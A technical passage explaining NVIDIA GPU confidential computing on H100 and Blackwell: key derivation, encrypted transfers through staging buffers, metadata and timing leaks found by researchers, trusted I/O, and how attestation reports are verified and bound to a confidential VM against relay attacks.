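The host could still pose as the GPU to the driver and as the driver to the GPU, agreeing on a different secret with each. To prevent this, the driver needs proof that a real GPU is at the other end. That proof depends on a private key that NVIDIA burns into each H100 when it makes the chip.

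The driver and the GPU derive a separate key for each use from the shared master secret. On an H100 there are 44:

| Component | Keys | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers in each direction (2), two kinds of memory-fault report (2) |
| SEC2 | 6 | An encryption key and a signing key each for applications, drivers and memory wiping |
| Copy engines | 32 | 8 engines × 2 directions × 2 privilege levels |

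One privilege level is for ordinary applications, and the other is for the drivers in the CVM's operating system. Applications receive the keys they need but not the drivers' keys. Using separate keys for each direction also prevents the host from sending the GPU's own messages back to it as if they came from the CVM.

Firm evidence supports this part of the account. Gu and colleagues found the keys in the open-source driver, and their modified encryption library recorded NVIDIA's closed software using several of them. They also found that one key, for encrypting memory-wiping commands, is not yet in use.

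If the driver shuts down, the session keys are lost, and the GPU will not begin a new handshake until it is reset. Operators therefore keep the driver loaded between jobs by running a small NVIDIA program in the CVM.

### The ready state

Even with keys in place, the driver of a GPU in full confidential mode waits for software in the CVM to set a "GPU-Ready" bit before the GPU accepts work. Normally, NVIDIA's attestation software checks the GPU's report and then sets the bit.

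Nertney and Mandakolathur write that programs can run only after attestation has succeeded. NVIDIA's release notes describe a weaker rule: a user inside the CVM can also set the bit by hand. Gu and colleagues show the command, which is a single line:

`nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`

A GPU in the ready state may therefore not have passed attestation. In devtools mode the bit is on from the start, although an attestation check would fail. The bit helps prevent work from starting too soon, but a remote customer should not accept it as evidence that the GPU passed attestation. In the running example, the model owner's key server should check the GPU's attestation result directly before releasing the key to the weights.

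### Wiping memory before reuse

A cloud company may give the same GPU to a new customer minutes after the last one leaves. A CPU can make a terminated CVM's memory unreadable by discarding the key that encrypts it. Hopper GPUs keep data in HBM as plaintext, so they have to overwrite it.

The complete wipe happens at a reset. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 makes sure the GPU has deleted the shared keys and cleared its memory before that memory becomes visible on the bus again. Gu and colleagues did not check for leftover data after a reset.

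They did observe the smaller wipes that happen while a CVM is running. When the driver frees GPU memory, it writes commands to overwrite that memory with zeros, dividing large areas into chunks. It signs the commands with a key reserved for this purpose and places them in the staging buffer. SEC2 checks each signature, wipes the chunk and signals that it has finished. After the last chunk, it also clears any copies left in the GPU's caches.

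The signatures prevent the host from altering the commands, but Gu and colleagues identified two weaknesses. The commands are in plaintext, so the host can see when the GPU is wiping memory. SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, and its completion signals travel back unprotected. A host could forge a signal and make the driver treat a wipe as finished before it was. The researchers do not report recovering any data this way, but they recommend protecting the signals. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

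### GPU memory is guarded, not encrypted

Many descriptions of confidential computing suggest that data stays encrypted while the GPU uses it, which could easily mislead readers into thinking that the H100 encrypts its memory as a CVM's processor does. NVIDIA says on its product page that the technology "encrypts and protects data during execution". Nertney and Mandakolathur refer at one point to keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories".

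NVIDIA's introduction to the H100 states that the HBM "is not encrypted", because NVIDIA considers memory inside the chip package safe from everyday physical attack tools. Encryption protects data on the PCIe bus and in the staging buffer. Inside the compute protected region, the weights, the prompt and the KV cache are in plaintext, and the firewall blocks the host from accessing them.

As in Graviton, leaving GPU memory unencrypted saves memory bandwidth but removes a second layer of defence. A host that got past the GPU's firewall would get the model in plaintext, whereas a host that reads a CVM's main memory without permission should get only ciphertext.

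For Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, the documentation of memory encryption differs by product. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell has its memory chips outside the GPU package, where an attacker could reach the connections more easily. NVIDIA states in its August 2025 release notes that this card encrypts the traffic between the GPU and those chips. It makes no such statement there about the B200, whose HBM is inside the package.

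Other parts of the design are the same in Hopper and Blackwell. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the same start-up sequence for both, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* confirms that Blackwell GPUs are also manufactured with a private signing key. But Gu and colleagues tested only H100s, so their count of 1,042 visible fields may not apply to a B200.

NVIDIA promises that Vera Rubin, the platform that follows Blackwell, will encrypt traffic between CPUs and GPUs, between GPUs, and on connections to other devices. Encrypting these links between chips does not imply that a Rubin GPU encrypts the data in its own memory. Unless NVIDIA states otherwise, a customer should assume that the B200 and Rubin, like the H100, rely on access control to protect their HBM.

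## Moving prompts, weights and commands across an untrusted bus

Once the CVM and the GPU share keys, the model owner's weights can cross the bus, but they have to go through the staging buffer, which the host can read and alter. Loading a model with 14 billion two-byte weights moves about 28 gigabytes through the buffer when the service starts. A 6,000-token prompt follows as a list of token numbers, roughly 24 kilobytes at four bytes each, and the answer comes back one token at a time.

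### A transfer in each direction

NVIDIA uses an encryption method called AES-GCM, with 256-bit keys. Besides the ciphertext, it produces an authentication tag, a short value that depends on the key and on every bit of the message. It also needs an initialization vector (IV), a 96-bit number that must never repeat under the same key. As Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the design, a prompt travels like this:

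1. Software in the CVM encrypts the prompt in private memory and calculates the tag.
2. It writes the ciphertext and the tag to the staging buffer.
3. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches them over PCIe.
4. The copy engine calculates the tag again. If the two tags differ, the transfer fails.
5. If they match, the decrypted prompt goes into the compute protected region, where the GPU's cores can use it.

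The answer takes the reverse route under a different key. A copy engine encrypts it as it leaves the protected region and writes the ciphertext and tag to the staging buffer. Software in the CVM copies both into private memory before checking the tag and decrypting, because otherwise the host could swap the data between the check and its use.

Most programs run unchanged under this scheme, but some features stop working. NVIDIA's release notes for driver 580 list the incompatible ones, including a function that registers a program's own memory so that the GPU can access it directly, and GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card exchange data with GPU memory without going through the CPU. Unified memory, which automatically moves data between the CPU and GPU on demand, still works, but every transfer is encrypted.

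### How tags and counters stop tampering and replay

AES-GCM encrypts a message *P* by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits *S*, which it generates from the key *K* and the IV:

*C* = *P* ⊕ *S*(*K*, IV)

The symbol ⊕ means that each bit of the result is 1 when the two input bits differ, so flipping a bit of the ciphertext *C* flips the same bit of the decrypted message. Without the tag, a host that cannot read the weights could still damage them in transit, and the model would give worse answers for no visible reason.

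The formula also shows why an IV must not repeat. If two messages use the same key and IV, the streams cancel out and *C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂, so the host learns exactly where the messages differ. Reusing an IV can also help an attacker forge tags.

More simply, a host could save a valid message and deliver it again later. Counters prevent this. Suppose the GPU has accepted messages 41 and 42 from the CVM, so its counter is at 43. The host puts message 41 back in the staging buffer with its original tag. The copy engine ignores any number that comes with the message and uses its own counter to calculate the tag, so the tags differ and it rejects the message. Message 44 would fail in the same way if the host delivered it early.

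GPU software sends work through channels, which are separate queues of commands. Gu and colleagues report that channels on the same copy engine share its keys, but each channel has its own counter for each direction.

Nertney and Mandakolathur say the key has to change after 2⁹⁶ − 1 messages. At a billion messages a second, reaching that limit would take more than two trillion years. Yet NVIDIA warns in the same release notes that a channel can run out of IVs and that its transfers will then fail. This is probably because NVIDIA's IVs are "deterministic", which usually means that one part is fixed and only the rest counts upwards. The usable range would then be much smaller than 2⁹⁶. If the fixed part differed between channels, it would also prevent two channels with the same key from using the same IV.

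Changing keys regularly avoids the problem and limits how much ciphertext an eavesdropper can collect under any one key. Driver 580 could not do this on Blackwell GPUs. Where key changes are unavailable, NVIDIA advises restarting the CVM.

### Why commands need protection too

The GPU also has to receive commands that specify what to do with the data. A copy engine encrypts whatever it moves out of the protected region, so a forged copy command would not give the host the weights in plaintext. But forged commands could overwrite some of the weights or run a different program. A host that could only read the commands would still learn which operations the GPU was performing and at which memory addresses.

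With an ordinary GPU, the driver writes a batch of commands into memory that both it and the GPU can access. It puts a pointer to the batch in a circular queue and advances a marker that shows where the queue's entries end. The GPU fetches the batch, runs it, and updates a completion signal that the driver monitors.

In confidential mode, those queues belong in the compute protected region, but the driver in the CVM cannot write there directly. The driver must send a command to set up a protected queue, but it has no protected queue to send it through.

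SEC2, the GPU's security processor, solves this problem with signed commands, as it does for memory wiping. The driver places a first batch of commands in the staging buffer. The batch is unencrypted but signed with an HMAC, a keyed hash that only someone with the session key can calculate. The host can read the batch, but it contains only predefined commands and no secrets.

The signed commands set up 16 work channels inside the protected region, each with a partner channel that tracks its progress. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the cycle that follows:

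1. The driver encrypts a batch of real work and a short launch command, and puts both in the staging buffer.
2. A fixed command, already waiting in the work channel, brings the launch command into the protected region and decrypts it.
3. The launch command decrypts the batch and starts it on another copy engine.
4. The partner channel moves the work channel back to its fixed command, ready for the next batch.
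5. The engines encrypt their completion signals and leave them in the staging buffer for the driver.

The driver can have at most sixteen batches running at once. SEC2 checked the fixed command as it entered the GPU, and everything the work channel runs afterwards arrives encrypted. The host therefore cannot write its own command that a work channel would accept.

This cycle comes from the open-source driver that manages unified memory. The programs that run a language model use CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs. CUDA's central components are closed-source.

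### Six paths and what each one exposes

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that everything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted and that the staging buffer contains only encrypted data. Gu and colleagues found exceptions to both statements. They studied an H100 attached to an AMD CVM, with driver versions 550 and 570, and identified six paths between the CVM and the GPU.

| Path | Encrypted | Only signed | Visible to the host |
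|---|---|---|---|
| Control messages between the driver and the GSP, which manages the GPU | Contents of commands and replies | None reported | Queue layout, message headers, read and write positions |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The data | None reported | Time taken, which partly reveals size |
| Memory-fault reports | Fault details | A flag marking the report as valid | A pointer that moves with each new fault |
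| Unified memory | Work commands and their completion signals | SEC2's set-up commands | Those set-up commands, SEC2's queue pointers and its completion signals |
| Memory wiping | Nothing | Wipe commands | The wipe commands and their completion signals |
| CUDA | Probably data, programs and launch settings | Unknown | Unknown |

The CUDA row matters most to customers, because CUDA moves the prompts, the weights and the programs that process them. The evidence for this row is also the weakest. Gu and colleagues' main clue is that CUDA's closed driver requests keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, as it would if it protected commands and data as described above. They call the rest of their account "reasoned speculation". Customers therefore still depend mainly on NVIDIA's own description of how prompts and weights are protected.

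### Exposed queue information

The clearest leak is in the control messages. Gu and colleagues intercepted every message the driver sent to the GSP, identified them using 1,588 command codes from NVIDIA's development kit, and compared them with what the hypervisor could see in shared memory. The messages' contents were encrypted, but the information used to manage the queue was in plaintext.

A host can therefore see when the driver sends a command and when the GSP answers. Some messages occupy more than one slot in the queue, and the researchers report that a host can infer the command type of these messages with high accuracy from the visible slot count. They do not give an error rate.

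The host can also change the read and write positions. It cannot alter an encrypted command, but Gu and colleagues warn that it could make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands. They do not report trying such an attack. They describe replay counters only for the copy engines, so it is unclear whether the GSP would reject a repeated control message. They propose encrypting the queue information along with the messages.

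SEC2's own queue has a similar weakness. Its pointers are in unprotected memory, so a host might direct SEC2 to a different batch of commands. The signature check should still stop SEC2 from running commands the host has written or changed. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting these pointers too.

### Timing

The second leak is the timing of transfers through the GSP. Gu and colleagues recorded all 4,394 such transfers over the life of one CVM, 453 reads and 3,941 writes, ranging from 8 to 4,096 bytes. Between 8 and 256 bytes, size made little difference to the timing because sending the request took most of the time. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An observer could probably tell a large transfer from a small one but could not work out the exact size of a small one.

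Even if every transfer had been the largest size, the total would have been 18 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of a 14-billion-weight model. This path carries the driver's housekeeping data, while bulk data goes through the copy engines. The experiment also did not test how precisely a hostile host could measure the same times.

Gu and colleagues propose making every request take the same time or adding random delays. Equal times would remove the signal but slow every small request to the speed of a large one. Random delays slow requests less, but an observer who sees many similar transfers can average them out.

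### What an observer could learn

Together, these leaks would let a host tell when the GPU's driver is busy, when it frees memory and when a program causes a fault. None of the experiments recovered a prompt, an answer or any weights.

A host might learn something about the length of answers. AES-GCM does not hide the size of a message, and NVIDIA notes that the serving program SGLang copies tokens back from the GPU at each step, so someone watching the staging buffer could plausibly count the steps. The count is harder to connect to one person on a busy server, where each step produces tokens for many users at once. The host can in any case see the encrypted replies leaving over the network.

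These findings may not apply to later drivers. By the time Gu and colleagues published, NVIDIA had already changed one of the six paths, giving memory wiping its own signing key instead of one shared with other tasks. The researchers attribute the leaks to the age of the software, much of which predates confidential mode. NVIDIA has to convert each path separately.

### Replacing the staging buffer with trusted I/O

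Trusted I/O lets an attested GPU read and write a CVM's private memory directly, so the driver no longer has to encrypt each transfer in software and copy it through a staging buffer. Trusted I/O combines three standards. SPDM identifies the device and sets up keys, as in the existing design. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware at both ends of the link. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls when a device may join a CVM and when it must leave. Intel's processor support for trusted I/O is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO.

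A GPU joins a CVM in four steps:

1. Trusted firmware on the processor's side opens an SPDM session with a security manager inside the GPU, and they turn on link encryption.
2. The host assigns the GPU to the CVM, and the GPU locks its configuration so that the host cannot quietly change it afterwards.
3. The CVM receives the GPU's certificates and measurements and decides whether to accept it.
4. If the CVM accepts, the processor's IOMMU, the unit that controls which memory each device can reach, starts to allow the GPU's requests to private memory.

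From then on, the GPU's requests carry a bit that marks them as trusted. Link encryption includes an integrity check, so someone with equipment on the bus cannot add the bit to their own packets.

Link encryption without the later steps would help much less. It stops an interposer on the bus from reading the traffic, but the processor decrypts the traffic on arrival. If the data then went into a staging buffer, the host's software could read anything the driver had not separately encrypted.

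With all four steps in place, the driver could keep its queues, pointers and completion signals in private memory. That would close most of the gaps listed in the table without a separate fix for each path. Someone with equipment on the bus could still see how much traffic passed and when.

### What supports trusted I/O at the end of 2026

No combination of GPU, processor and driver on NVIDIA's list of supported platforms comes with trusted I/O. The list covers the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 with certain AMD and Intel processors but does not mention TDISP or link encryption.

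The hardware arrived before the software. When Intel announced TDX Connect for its Xeon 6 processors, it expected operating systems and devices to be ready late in 2025. At NVIDIA's GTC conference in 2026, Intel was still demonstrating TDX Connect as a preview. In September 2026, Intel's drafts for community review included a revised software interface for what it calls a simplified TDX Connect architecture. AMD's *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* (2025) is labelled "Technical Preview".

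Linux gained its first support for link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, lists four phases of work: link encryption, locking and accepting a device, access to private memory, and device attestation. The accompanying patches, for AMD processors, belong to the second phase. Intel's support was further behind. In March, Xu (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, proposed patches that add only link encryption, and called the plan to include them in Linux 7.1 "quite aggressive".

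NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about whether trusted I/O is available yet. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it in one passage as an option for Blackwell GPUs with a compatible processor, firmware and driver, and in another as a future feature. According to the release notes, every confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers with driver 580, and Gu and colleagues found the same in the notes for driver 590. NVIDIA later tested a B300 with driver 595, probably also with staging buffers, because the server ran Linux 6.17, two versions before Linux added link encryption, and NVIDIA named the speed of encrypted transfers as a possible bottleneck.

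A cloud company could in principle run its own modified kernel with an early driver. Unless there is evidence that it does, a customer should assume that a confidential NVIDIA GPU still uses a staging buffer. The white paper describes trusted I/O only for Blackwell, so owners of H100s and H200s will probably never get it.

### What joins the trusted computing base

With a staging buffer, the GPU can access only the data the CVM sends it. An attacker who compromised the GPU's firmware could read the weights and prompts on the card, but the processor would still block the GPU from accessing the rest of the CVM's private memory.

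Trusted I/O removes that barrier. The private memory of an inference service can also hold the keys for its users' TLS connections, the key to the weights, and prompts that have not yet reached the GPU. A flaw in the GPU that lets an attacker control its memory requests could expose all of these. Gu and colleagues explain that TDX Connect therefore requires the CVM to include the device in its trusted computing base before the device can access private memory.

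The trusted computing base also includes the security manager inside the GPU, the encryption hardware at both ends of the link, and the IOMMU with the tables that record which device may reach which memory. On Intel servers, the TDX Module manages those mappings. A PCIe switch between the processor and the GPU can stay outside the trusted computing base if it forwards the encrypted traffic without decrypting it. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, TDISP can run through a switch only if the switch supports this.

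Trusted I/O also makes it more dangerous to admit the wrong device. Today, a CVM that accepts a compromised GPU exposes the data it sends to that GPU. Under trusted I/O, the same mistake could also expose the rest of the CVM's memory. AMD therefore requires that the CVM be able to establish trust in a device before the host brings it inside the CVM's trust boundary.

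## Checking a GPU's attestation report and tying it to the virtual machine

In the running example, the model owner's key server has checked the CVM's quote but has no evidence about the GPU. An H100 in confidential mode can supply an attestation report, a signed list of measurements of its firmware and settings. The key server needs a verifier to check that report. The report alone does not show that the GPU it describes is the one that will receive the weights, so the key server has to establish that too.

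### Five certificates behind one signature

The signature on the report is useful only if the verifier can trace the signing key to NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues extracted the certificate chain from an H100 and found five certificates: attestation, device identity, provisioner, model and root. The key in each certificate signs the certificate before it. The GPU supplies the first two, and the NVIDIA driver in the CVM supplies the rest.

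The GPU signs its reports with an attestation key derived from its built-in secret and measurements of certain firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. The permanent key that NVIDIA burns into the chip signs a certificate for the attestation key, not the reports themselves. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results its verifiers return, the verifier compares a firmware identifier in the certificate with the one in the report. An attacker who extracted the attestation key from a GPU with flawed old firmware should therefore be unable to sign a convincing report about new firmware.

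### The verifier's procedure

Gu and colleagues describe the order of the checks, and NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists the errors these checks can produce. The VBIOS in the table is the start-up firmware stored on the card.

| Step | Attack it stops | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the certificate chain | Presenting a device that has no NVIDIA identity | The chain has more or fewer than five certificates |
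| 2. Replace the root certificate with a trusted local copy and check every signature | Presenting a forged chain with its own root | Chain validation fails |
| 3. Ask NVIDIA whether it has revoked any certificate | Using a GPU whose keys have leaked | Status "revoked"; NVIDIA advises replacing the device |
| 4. Request a report with a fresh nonce | Replaying an old report | The nonce in the report differs from the one sent |
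| 5. Check the report's signature | Altering the measurements | Signature verification fails |
| 6. Read the driver and VBIOS versions | Misstating which versions are installed | The report and the driver give different versions |
| 7. Fetch the signed reference values for those versions | Supplying false reference values | The file is missing, badly signed or revoked |
| 8. Compare the 64 measurement records | Changing the firmware or settings | A list of the records that do not match |
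| 9. Apply the relying party's own policy | Using a genuine GPU in an unacceptable state | The earlier checks pass, but the key server refuses |

The verifier needs its own copy of the root certificate rather than the one the driver supplies, because a compromised driver could forge an entire certificate chain in which every signature is valid.

Revocation matters more for GPUs than for most websites, whose certificates expire within months. In a sample result published by Intel (2026), the GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999, so in practice NVIDIA can withdraw a GPU's identity only by revoking its certificate. The verifier sends a nonce with each revocation query so the host cannot replay an old "good" answer. If NVIDIA has put a certificate on hold, the result includes a warning, and the relying party's policy should specify how to handle it.

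NVIDIA publishes reference values in signed files called reference integrity manifests (RIMs), one for each driver version and one for each VBIOS version. The verifier looks them up by name, such as `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05`, an example from IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*. GH100 is the H100's chip, and 535.104.05 is the driver version. Each manifest has its own certificate chain. The verifier completes the chain with another local root and checks it for revocation.

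In this lookup, the verifier chooses reference values based on the version in the evidence, so a GPU running an old, flawed release will match the manifest for that release unless NVIDIA has revoked it. The relying party should therefore set its own minimum versions.

Each of the 64 records contains a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. NVIDIA measures selected firmware and important registers, because measuring everything in the GPU would be impractical. The driver and VBIOS manifests cover different records, and the verifier returns an error if both have an active value for the same one. A GPU left in devtools mode also fails at this step, so a mismatch can have a harmless cause.

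A companion page of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users with a mismatch to reset the GPU and try again, and if that fails, to stop using it and tell the machine's owner. This is sensible for a fault, but in confidential computing the owner may be the attacker. A host can also cause network errors deliberately, so a verifier that skips the revocation check when the service is unreachable would let the host disable that check.

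### A modified driver can still pass

A developer found that the "driver measurements" in a GPU's report do not cover the NVIDIA driver, despite their name. The developer had compiled and loaded a modified driver for another project, and the GPU's measurements still matched NVIDIA's manifests. The result is described in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum.

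According to a reply in the thread, the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses (settings fixed in the chip) and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. The "driver" manifest contains reference values for that firmware. NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver program itself, which runs on the CPU.

The driver holds the session keys and controls what gets encrypted. The security company CENSUS warns in its evaluation *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) that a malicious driver could tamper with the SPDM session or the encryption. The CPU's attestation therefore has to cover the driver. CENSUS suggests two Linux features for this: dm-verity, which checks each disk block against a known hash as the system reads it, and IMA, which records measurements of files as the system uses them. Either feature helps only if the CPU quote reflects its settings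 or results, which a launch measurement of the virtual firmware alone would not include.

### Where to run the check

The procedure can run in the CVM, at NVIDIA or at a third party.

| Verifier | Whom the relying party trusts about the GPU | If NVIDIA's services are down |
|---|---|---|
| Local verifier in the CVM | The CVM's software, plus NVIDIA for reference values and revocation | The check fails without revocation data |
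| NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) | NVIDIA, including the service itself | No result |
| Intel Trust Authority | NVIDIA for the GPU result and Intel for passing it on | No token, even if the CPU's evidence is valid |
| Trust Outpost, run on the customer's premises | Whoever runs it, plus NVIDIA for the underlying data | The check can continue with stored data |

The local verifier is the easiest to automate. In NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata*, it runs inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM) before any of the customer's containers start. However, remote parties receive its result through the CVM, and an operator could write an image that reports success without checking anything. The CPU quote therefore has to cover the verifier program too.

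With NRAS, the key server instead receives a token signed by NVIDIA. NVIDIA calls this option "most secure" in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. The label is partly fair because every relying party already depends on NVIDIA for the GPU's keys and reference values, so NRAS adds no new company to trust. However, it adds an online service that an intruder could take over. Two of its error codes mention an enclave and a "Nitro" attestation document, which suggests that NVIDIA runs part of NRAS in Amazon's version of a TEE.

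Intel Trust Authority checks the CPU quote itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS, and returns one token containing both results. Intel warns that the service issues no token if NRAS is unavailable and that the nonce may expire during a long delay, so it recommends that client programs retry. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier, which avoids the call to NRAS but still needs NVIDIA's manifests and revocation data.

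Running an independent verifier doesn't necessarily avoid NRAS. An organisation can use Trustee to host its own verifier and key server, but NVIDIA's instructions configure Trustee to send GPU evidence to NRAS. A site with no internet connection can instead use Trust Outpost, which requires an agreement with NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says that Trust Outpost stores copies of the manifests and revocation data locally. These copies may be out of date and miss a recent revocation.

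Even when NVIDIA's services are running, they may be slow for users without an API key, a password-like code that identifies the customer. NVIDIA announced that it would limit the rate of these users' requests from 15 August 2025. A key server that checks many machines should therefore have an API key.

### Who decides when the GPU can start work

Sources disagree about whether the GPU itself blocks work until it has passed attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) states that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. NVIDIA's documents contradict this. In the start-up sequence that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, the driver and the GPU agree on session keys one step before attestation, so the GPU does not withhold the keys until attestation succeeds.

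The driver imposes the restriction later, by waiting for a ready bit that either the attestation software or a user can set, as NVIDIA's H100 release notes confirm (NVIDIA (2024)). NVIDIA's late-2025 operations guide (NVIDIA (2025)) describes the ready state as the driver's way of tracking whether the infrastructure has passed attestation. But Google Cloud's *Verify Confidential Computing is enabled on GPUs* tells customers to set the state by hand after every reboot, and its instructions do not include an attestation check.

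Software in the CVM controls when the GPU can start work by setting a ready bit. It should set the bit only after a successful check, but a badly built image sets it even without one. CENSUS found that the GPU's report does not include the ready state, so a remote verifier cannot use the report to tell whether the bit is set.

### Two valid results from different machines

Suppose the operator in the running example has two servers. Server A runs the expected CVM, but its GPU is in ordinary mode. Server B has a genuine H100 in confidential mode. The key server requests evidence about both the CPU and the GPU and sends the nonce 83b1…f02c.

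The operator passes the nonce to the CVM on server A, which returns a quote, and to server B, which returns a GPU report. Both signatures are valid, both nonces are correct, and all the measurements match their reference values. If the key server treats the quote and report as proof of a single protected machine, it will release the key to the CVM on server A. Unless the software there requires a confidential GPU, it will load the weights onto an unprotected one, and the host can copy them.

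This is a relay attack, and it works because nothing in the GPU's evidence identifies the CVM. NVIDIA's verifiers return results that include the GPU's model, a unique device number, the firmware versions, the nonce and whether debugging is on. The device number identifies the GPU that signed the report, but not the virtual machine using that GPU.

*Proof of Cloud* describes a similar "mix-and-match" attack, in which an attacker combines a CVM's evidence with evidence from another machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that records how a server started. It proposes linking the two pieces of evidence cryptographically so that both must come from the same physical server. To help here, that link would have to extend to the GPU.

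### How the driver ties the GPU to the CVM

In an ordinary deployment, the link between the CVM and the GPU is the driver. The argument has four premises:

1. The CPU quote shows that a genuine CVM is running known software, including an unmodified NVIDIA driver.
2. That driver agrees on session keys only with a device that proves it is a genuine NVIDIA GPU.
3. The driver obtains the attestation report from the same GPU.
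4. The driver encrypts weights and prompts with keys from that session before they leave the CVM.

If all four are true, the GPU in the report is the one that receives the data. The host relays every message but does not have the session keys, so it cannot read the weights or send them to a different GPU that could decrypt them.

The argument also applies if the host replaces the GPU after the check. The new GPU would not have the session keys, so transfers to it would fail. The driver would have to start again with the new device, and the CVM should then repeat the attestation.

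The first premise matters most, because the other three describe how an unmodified driver behaves. If the operator can change the driver without changing the CPU's measurements, the modified driver can present a report from server B while sending plaintext to the GPU in server A. The evidence for the fourth premise is incomplete, because CUDA's central components are closed-source and Gu and colleagues could only infer how they protect data.

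Trust in the GPU therefore depends on the CPU quote. *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of confidential machines, calls the CPU the "attestation trust anchor". Researchers have shown, using a borrowed GPU report, that an attacker who can forge CPU quotes does not need to break the GPU. A later section covers this attack.

### Shared nonces

The simplest proposed remedy is to send the same nonce to the CPU and the GPU. This shows that both pieces of evidence are recent and were produced for the same request, but it does not stop the attack above, in which the operator forwarded one nonce to two servers.

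A key server could also require the GPU's nonce to be a hash of the key server's nonce and the CVM's public key. A report made for one CVM would then be useless to another. But a GPU signs whatever nonce its driver sends, so an operator who controls the software on server B could request a report with the required value. Nonces prove that evidence is fresh, but no choice of nonce can show where two devices are.

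### Putting the GPU report inside the CPU quote

A CVM can also include the GPU's report in its own quote. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a live service that does this. Manifold Labs built the service, which rents out machines owned by anonymous providers and so has to assume the hosts are hostile.

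About every 72 minutes, a checking machine sends each CVM a nonce. Software in the CVM obtains a signed report on its GPUs, adds details about the machine, and puts the result in the quote's user data field. Manifold's key server then has Intel verify the quote, compares the measurements with the expected values, and checks the NVIDIA report. If any check fails, the service stops sending work to that machine.

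The field holds only 64 bytes, too few for a GPU report with 64 hashes, so the field presumably contains a hash of the report, and the report itself is sent alongside.

This method prevents the host from replacing the GPU report after the CVM has produced the quote. It also shows that the measured CVM presented the report, which two separate attestation results do not show. It does not show where the CVM got the report, so a dishonest driver could put another GPU's report in the quote and the quote's signature would still be valid.

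Manifold reduces that risk by installing the NVIDIA drivers on an encrypted disk. The CVM receives the disk key only after measurements of its firmware, kernel and early start-up software match the expected values. The provider therefore cannot open the disk and install a different driver.

The service also ties each CVM to the internet address from which it first passed attestation. This is much weaker evidence, because a provider can route several machines through one address. Patidar and colleagues present it only as a way to make moving a CVM harder.

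### Combined tokens

A combined token from Intel Trust Authority lets the relying party check one signature and write one policy for both the CPU and the GPU. Intel's signature also prevents anyone from later pairing the CPU result from one check with the GPU result from another.

The token does not prove that the two devices are in the same machine. Intel's client collects the CPU and GPU evidence separately, and Intel's documentation allows the GPU to be "local or remote". The driver only has to run on the same server as the GPU, and the two-server setup in the relay example would meet that requirement. The token is a good way to deliver the evidence, but the relying party still has to know that trustworthy software in the CVM collected it.

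### Trusted I/O

Trusted I/O moves part of the link between the GPU and the CVM from software into hardware. Once the CVM has accepted one GPU, the host cannot connect a different one to the same memory without being detected.

The CVM's software still decides which device to accept, and a badly written image could accept a GPU that had failed its checks. A remote key server also has to determine which device the CVM accepted, for example from a hash of the GPU's evidence in the CPU quote. Trusted I/O would therefore work best with a nested report. Until NVIDIA's platforms support trusted I/O, customers have to rely on the driver.

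### CENSUS's test on Google Cloud

CENSUS tried to build the whole chain on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX processors and H100s, and published the results in April 2025. Intel's combined attestation did not work on Google Cloud at the time because of compatibility problems. (Intel now supports GPU attestation on some clouds, but its documentation does not name them.) CENSUS therefore joined the two checks by hand:

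1. The client sends a nonce to a server program in the CVM.
2. The program creates a key pair and a certificate. It returns the certificate with a TDX quote that contains the nonce and the certificate's hash.
3. The client checks the quote, the measurements, the nonce and the hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the program is using the same certificate.
5. The program checks that the GPU is in confidential mode, is not in devtools mode and is ready. It then has NRAS verify the GPU with a new nonce and returns the token.
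6. The client checks the token against its policy and uploads its work over the same connection.

The certificate ties the connection to the CVM, so the host cannot replace the GPU token in transit to the client. The tie between the CVM and the GPU is weaker, because the client depends on the server program to query the right GPU. The program also chooses the nonce for the GPU check, so the client relies on it to ensure that the report is fresh.

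The result is therefore only as reliable as the client's knowledge of the software in the CVM, and CENSUS could verify only part of that software. It reproduced the measurement of the virtual firmware with a Google tool, but Google does not publish the firmware's source code. It also correctly predicted one of TDX's four runtime registers but did not try to predict another, which is harder to reproduce.

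CENSUS's set-up script installed the NVIDIA driver when the virtual machine first started, so measurements of the firmware and kernel alone would not cover it. A customer who copied the set-up would also need dm-verity, IMA or something similar. Otherwise, the first premise of the argument would be unproved even if both the CPU and the GPU passed attestation.

CENSUS also reports that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key. Intel could therefore in principle sign a false quote that passed every check, though CENSUS considers this unlikely. CENSUS also found a bug in Intel's verification service, described it as non-malicious, and reported it to Intel. It advises clients to compare every token with the original quote, because a client that reads only the verdict is trusting Intel's service instead of the hardware.

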